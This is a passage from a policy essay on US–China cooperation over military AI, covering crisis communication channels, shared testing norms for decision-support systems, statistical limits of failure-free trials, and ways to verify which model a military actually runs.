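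China has also cut off talks in protest. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, including one on maritime safety, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Its defence minister refused a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two sides were rebuilding contact by April 2024, when their defence chiefs spoke (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). That November, China's minister declined to meet his US counterpart, the first breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). He did so only days after Biden and Xi had issued their statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima, so the leaders' agreement did not keep their defence ministers talking.

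The one clear success was a phone call in October 2020. US intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Milley later told Congress that he had made the call to reduce tension. It corrected the sort of misreading that a false AI warning could cause, though Milley called after worry had been rising for days, not in the last hour of a crisis.

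That success depended on having somebody to call. Li's successor, Liu Zhenli, spoke to Milley's successor in December 2023 and has been under investigation since January 2026. With so many senior PLA posts vacant or held temporarily, a US officer may not know who has the authority to answer. A duty desk with a template would be less vulnerable to purges than a relationship between two generals, as long as the person at the desk is allowed to reply without asking permission.

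### Proposals that look like traps

Chinese officials have some strategic reasons for not answering hotline calls. In June 2023, after a Chinese warship cut across the path of a US destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. On this view, a hotline makes US patrols safer and so encourages more of them. Chinese officials could also see a limit on AI as a trap if it froze the PLA's progress while the PLA is behind, a worry Jin Liang raised about the A Coruña declaration.

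This suspicion is a serious objection to a treaty that caps what each side may build, but a weaker one to Qi's channel, which would let both countries develop any system they liked. Both would have the same obligations, and Qi himself is a Chinese scholar. His essay isn't government policy, but Beijing has publicly agreed to some kind of AI incident channel. China could also learn from US messages, which matters because its military expects to face US software.

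The objection about patrols is harder to answer, because a channel that prevented accidental wars would also make it safer for US ships to stay where they are. To accept the channel, China would have to decide that an accidental war was worse. It did cooperate on military communication for long periods when relations were good, so the disagreement seems to be more about what China would have to accept in return than about whether to communicate at all.

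Washington also seems to have doubts, given Trump's reluctance about guardrails and the slow work on the military memorandum. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders met anyway. That is mildly encouraging, although keeping a summit is easier for a president than admitting a mistake is for a duty officer.

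The two governments could test how quickly each side replies on their new channel before any crisis. Operators of the Washington–Moscow link have tested it every hour, sending passages of literature when they had no other message to send. China and the United States could send a blank copy of Qi's template at random times, including the early morning and public holidays, and record how long a reply took. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its AI systems. If replies regularly took two hours, commanders would at least know not to rely on the channel.

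## Whether rivals could agree on how to test decision support

Better testing would catch some false warnings before a headquarters acted on them and had to explain them to a rival. Just before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected China and the United States to compare how they test advanced models. AsiaOne's account of his remarks after the summit includes human involvement and unspecified "other safeguards", but not testing. On the day the two presidents met, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

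Countries that reject regulation could still adopt a testing norm, which is a shared expectation about what a military must test, and how, before it relies on a system. Two countries can hold the same expectation without a regulator to enforce it.

### Four things governments could agree to do

| Step | What a government reveals | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish testing principles | What its forces are supposed to test | How strict the text is, but not whether anyone follows it |
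| Share test methods | How its testers look for faults, and so which faults worry them | Whether the methods work on the rival's own systems |
| Run the same unclassified test separately | Its scores on a public task, if it releases them | Whether the scores look plausible beside the rival's own |
| Inspect each other's results | Raw results, and something about the system that produced them | Whether the reported scores are genuine |

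Unofficial talks have made the most progress on principles. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes 22 practices, covering both decision support and weapons, that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts drew up over nearly two years. The fuller text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), calls for assessing how well people can supervise a system "under operational conditions", which would include tired officers in a hurry. It also requires militaries to set clear "negligible limits" for the errors of generative AI in critical decision support and keep errors within them. It proposes no figure, so one military could set its limit at one error in a hundred while another chose one in a million.

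The same text suggests that states consider publishing their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and how severe a possible accident would be. Britain's JSP 936 already sets out some of these criteria, so this first step would require more change from the PLA. The Chinese experts didn't speak for the PLA, but their participation suggests that the subject isn't off limits.

Several people have proposed sharing testing methods. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with how to organize a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but would withhold the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange testing protocols for several dangers, including mistaken recommendations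 that could badly damage critical infrastructure. This is close to decision support, but for infrastructure such as a power grid rather than a military headquarters. Qi addresses military systems most directly, suggesting in the essays by Xiao and colleagues that China and the United States might eventually share some testing and validation practices in a "limited and localized" way.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a test because it is useful at home and not in return for a concession. They don't want the talks to aim for shared norms. Under parallel action, cheating is fairly pointless, since a military that skips a useful test mainly harms itself. But a rival has little reason to believe that the test took place.

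Something like the third step has already happened with civilian models. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's. However, none of these proposals would have the Chinese and US militaries run the same test or share their results with each other.

Most proposals for closer sharing are for allies. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests that Washington and its allies share AI models, write common technical standards and adopt best practices for testing. It suggests that Washington work with China only on "areas of mutual interest". For rivals, the closest of the 22 practices to inspection is the question of whether anyone outside the country concerned should help investigate serious accidents.

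### A test with flooded bridges

A shared test of how well officers catch bad advice need not involve a military system or even a military task. Suppose a storm has flooded a river delta, and officers must decide whether to send a relief convoy across each of 40 bridges. A screen shows a recommendation to cross or wait, with a short reason. The officers can also open satellite images, river-gauge readings and messages from drivers, and these sources contain enough evidence to expose any bad recommendation.

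The organizers write all the recommendations in advance and make four of the 40 wrong. The test uses no AI model, so neither country reveals anything about its own. For each officer, the organizers choose at random which four bridges get wrong recommendations, so the errors don't always fall on the hardest bridges. One group of 30 officers gets four minutes for each bridge, and another gets 40 seconds. A third group works without recommendations, to show how often officers are right by themselves.

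The results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| | Four minutes per bridge | 40 seconds per bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 72 of 120 (60%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 54 of 1,080 (5%) | 22 of 1,080 (2%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 1,098 of 1,200 (91.5%) | 1,082 of 1,200 (90.2%) |

The hurried officers missed twice as many bad recommendations, 96 instead of 48. But they also rejected fewer good ones, because they had less time to question them, so their overall score barely fell. A military that reported only the overall score would conclude that rushing its officers did almost no harm. Each country would therefore have to report both how many bad recommendations its officers caught and how many good ones they rejected.

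One wrong recommendation in ten is probably more than officers would meet with a good tool, and it might keep them unusually alert. Planting one in a hundred would be more realistic, but each group of 30 officers would then see only about 12 errors, too few for a reliable measurement. Even 120 errors provide less information than 120 independent tests would, because each officer sees four of them and a careless officer can miss all four.

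Translation could spoil the comparison between countries. If the English screen labels a bridge "safe" and the Chinese one labels it "probably safe", differences in the results will partly reflect the translation. The two sides would also need new cases for each round, since officers could study the old ones. Each side could write half the cases and check the other's half.

The test would measure officers, not their software, and officers may be more careful or more frightened when the recommendation is to fire a missile. The scores could also help an enemy. If Chinese planners learned that hurried US officers accept four out of five bad recommendations, they would have good reason to put those officers under time pressure. A government could limit this risk by testing cadets or civilian emergency staff, or by publishing only whether extra time or training helped.

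A military's own commanders should see the full test figures. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer 2024), a summary of a panel at the Seoul summit, emphasizes getting test results to the people who use these systems and decide when to use them. A commander who knew that his staff caught 20% of errors when they spent 40 seconds on each target might have them review fewer targets in an hour.

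### How many trials are enough

Officers in the bridge test would make plenty of mistakes for testers to count, but a serious software failure may be so rare that testers never see one. They would then have to work out how strongly the absence of failures suggests that the software is reliable.

Suppose the software fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, testers ask how high *p* could be if a clean record still had a 5% chance of happening:

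(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, testers would have seen at least one failure in 300 trials more than 95% of the time. It isn't an estimate of the failure rate, and software that passes all 300 trials may never fail at all. If one trial fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need roughly 475 trials instead of 300 to support 1%.

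Even 3,000 trials without a failure don't prove very much for a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets a day. The system could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean an average of one wrong strike a day.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers use 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 roads, and the software tends to get either all or none of a road's images right. In the worst case, that amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

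Trwial results are weaker evidence about a system after an update, because the trials tested the old version. If experts can score 100 plans a day, they would need a month to score 3,000, and under Hegseth's 30-day target the next version could arrive as they finished. Testers can rerun automated trials overnight, but if developers have tuned the new version on the same 3,000 cases, a clean score shows mainly that it has learned those cases.

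An enemy who adapts is a bigger problem for the calculation, because the bound applies only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose one kind of camouflage always hides launchers from the software but appears in only one of every 5,000 road scenes. There is a 55% chance that 3,000 random scenes would include none of it (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). The testers could then correctly report a bound of 0.1%. Once the enemy discovers this, it will put that camouflage on every launcher, and the software will miss them all.

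A red team can look for such tricks, but finding none doesn't give a bound like 3/*n*, because nobody knows what share of the enemy's possible tricks it tried. A testing norm should therefore include both kinds of evidence and keep them separate.

### What a shared test would give away

Governments would worry most about exposing their data and weak points. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare several kinds of technical cooperation by how much each could strengthen a rival, leak secrets or create openings for sabotage. They consider written protocols and research on verification easier to share than evaluations and infrastructure. Unlike a protocol that records what both sides already know, an evaluation can uncover something new.

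This favors sharing methods over testing real systems together. The bridge test avoids part of the problem because it evaluates people and uses no secret data. A shared test of each country's launcher detector would be much harder to justify, since the best test images would show what that country's satellites can see.

Some Americans value the talks partly for what China might reveal. Former US officials say the talks offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may help to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to send people who know very little.

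Tests can also teach an opponent how to deceive a system. Any competent tester already knows the general method of changing the camouflage and checking whether the detector's score drops, but an opponent could use the specific pattern that dropped the score to zero against the detector. Models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, so a trick that a US red team finds on its own detector may also work on China's. Both militaries would want to keep such a discovery secret, even if publishing it would let them both fix the fault.

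One side could also hide a flaw in jointly written test software so that its own systems pass. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them. That should work for the bridge test, because it contains nothing either side needs to keep secret.

Commercial models add a practical difficulty because a company may change its model between the Chinese test and the American one. The two sides could instead start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. If both ran the same test on the same copy, they should get nearly the same score. If the Chinese testers got 88% and the Americans got 70%, they would know they had run the test differently, perhaps by wording the instructions in another way. They could fix that before comparing more important results. This would check their testing methods without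 revealing anything about either military's own tools.

### Checking which model is running

If China reported that its planning tool had passed an agreed test, the United States would have to believe that China had tested the same tool that Chinese headquarters use.

China could solve part of this problem simply by publishing a digital fingerprint of the model it tested. This is a short string of characters, computed from the model's file, that changes if anyone alters a single number in the model. Publishing it would not reveal the model. In principle, China could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the model with that fingerprint produced the reported answers. Such proofs still take a great deal of computing for large models.

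Neither technique shows what is running in a headquarters. To check that, a US inspector would need access to the computers there, or to hardware that reports the model's fingerprint and that China can't tamper with. The inspector would also need to know what instructions, data and memory the model is using. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, fewer than 50 extra words changed a model's behavior considerably but would not have changed its fingerprint.

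Most research on verifying AI agreements addresses systems that are larger and more visible than decision-support tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on whether large-scale AI development and deployment follow agreed rules. It acknowledges that some checks would miss deployments that aren't public, and it treats sensors that measure AI chips' workload as an open research problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Even with that much money, a state would find it difficult to hide a huge data center, but it could far more easily hide a planning tool that runs on a few machines in a bunker.

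Verification could work better if it were limited in scope. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with agreed sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Bucknall and colleagues use the treaty as an example of limiting what inspectors can learn. A version for AI might let inspectors confirm one model's fingerprint on one machine in a neutral building. This would prove that the tested model exists, but not that any commander relies on it. Open Skies also depended on its members' continued consent. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

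A military can much more easily use the same fingerprint to check its own software, and neither country needs the other's permission to do so. When a headquarters starts its software, a program can compare the fingerprint with the one on the test certificate and warn the staff if the two differ. The staff would then know whether the 3,000 clean trials were run on the version they are using.

### Aircraft, nuclear locks and safety institutes

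Civil aviation shows that China and the United States can rely on each other's tests. Under a 2005 agreement, each country's regulator can accept much of the other's aircraft certification work instead of repeating it. Airlines and manufacturers in both countries want this because it makes them money.

Regulators also demand far more safety than testing alone can show. They want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead study how each part can fail, add backups and calculate the chance that everything fails at once. They can't yet do this for a language model. Bucknall and colleagues find that formal methods, which prove that a system meets its specification, are inadequate for language models and for complex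 agents that interact with people.

An aircraft's design also stays the same until a regulator approves a change, and hazards such as weather don't adapt to exploit its weaknesses, as an adversary would. Singer makes a similar point about crash tests for cars, arguing that AI models change after release in ways that cars do not. Enforcement differs too. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft before the United States did. China could see the wreckage and close its own airspace, but it cannot stop a US headquarters from using a piece of software.

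Nuclear safety is a closer match politically, since the countries that cooperated were enemies. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

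Decision support is harder to separate from the means of fighting than a warhead's lock is, because a test that helps an army remove errors from its targeting software also helps it hit more targets, while a better lock doesn't make the warhead more destructive. The comparison with locks works best for false warnings, which both countries want to prevent in peacetime. It would be reasonable to give a rival a method for checking whether warning software counts the same launcher twice.

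In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and compared their methods. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control to progress, and it is a precedent for inspecting results. But each side could measure the explosions itself because they shook the ground, whereas a headquarters' error rate exists only in records that the headquarters can edit.

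The government institutes that test civilian AI are the closest technical precedent. The US and British institutes have tested models together, and an international network of institutes used Inspect, a British testing tool, and Moonshot, from Singapore, in a pilot exercise. They have already done some of the practical work of running one test in several countries. But these were friendly governments testing civilian models, and none had to fear that another would use the results to deceive its army. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China was not among the network's first members.

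China wouldn't have to join the network to use its methods. Inspect is open-source, so Chinese testers could download it and run the same test on the same open-weight model as their US counterparts. The governments would still have to decide who those testers are, which is difficult because expertise and authority are held by different bodies. Several US agencies help evaluate models, but none is clearly in charge, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

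The choice of delegates was already a problem at the 2024 Geneva talks. Singer writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted to end export controls. If that happens again, the Chinese delegates will be unable to explain how the PLA tests its systems, even if Beijing wants them to.
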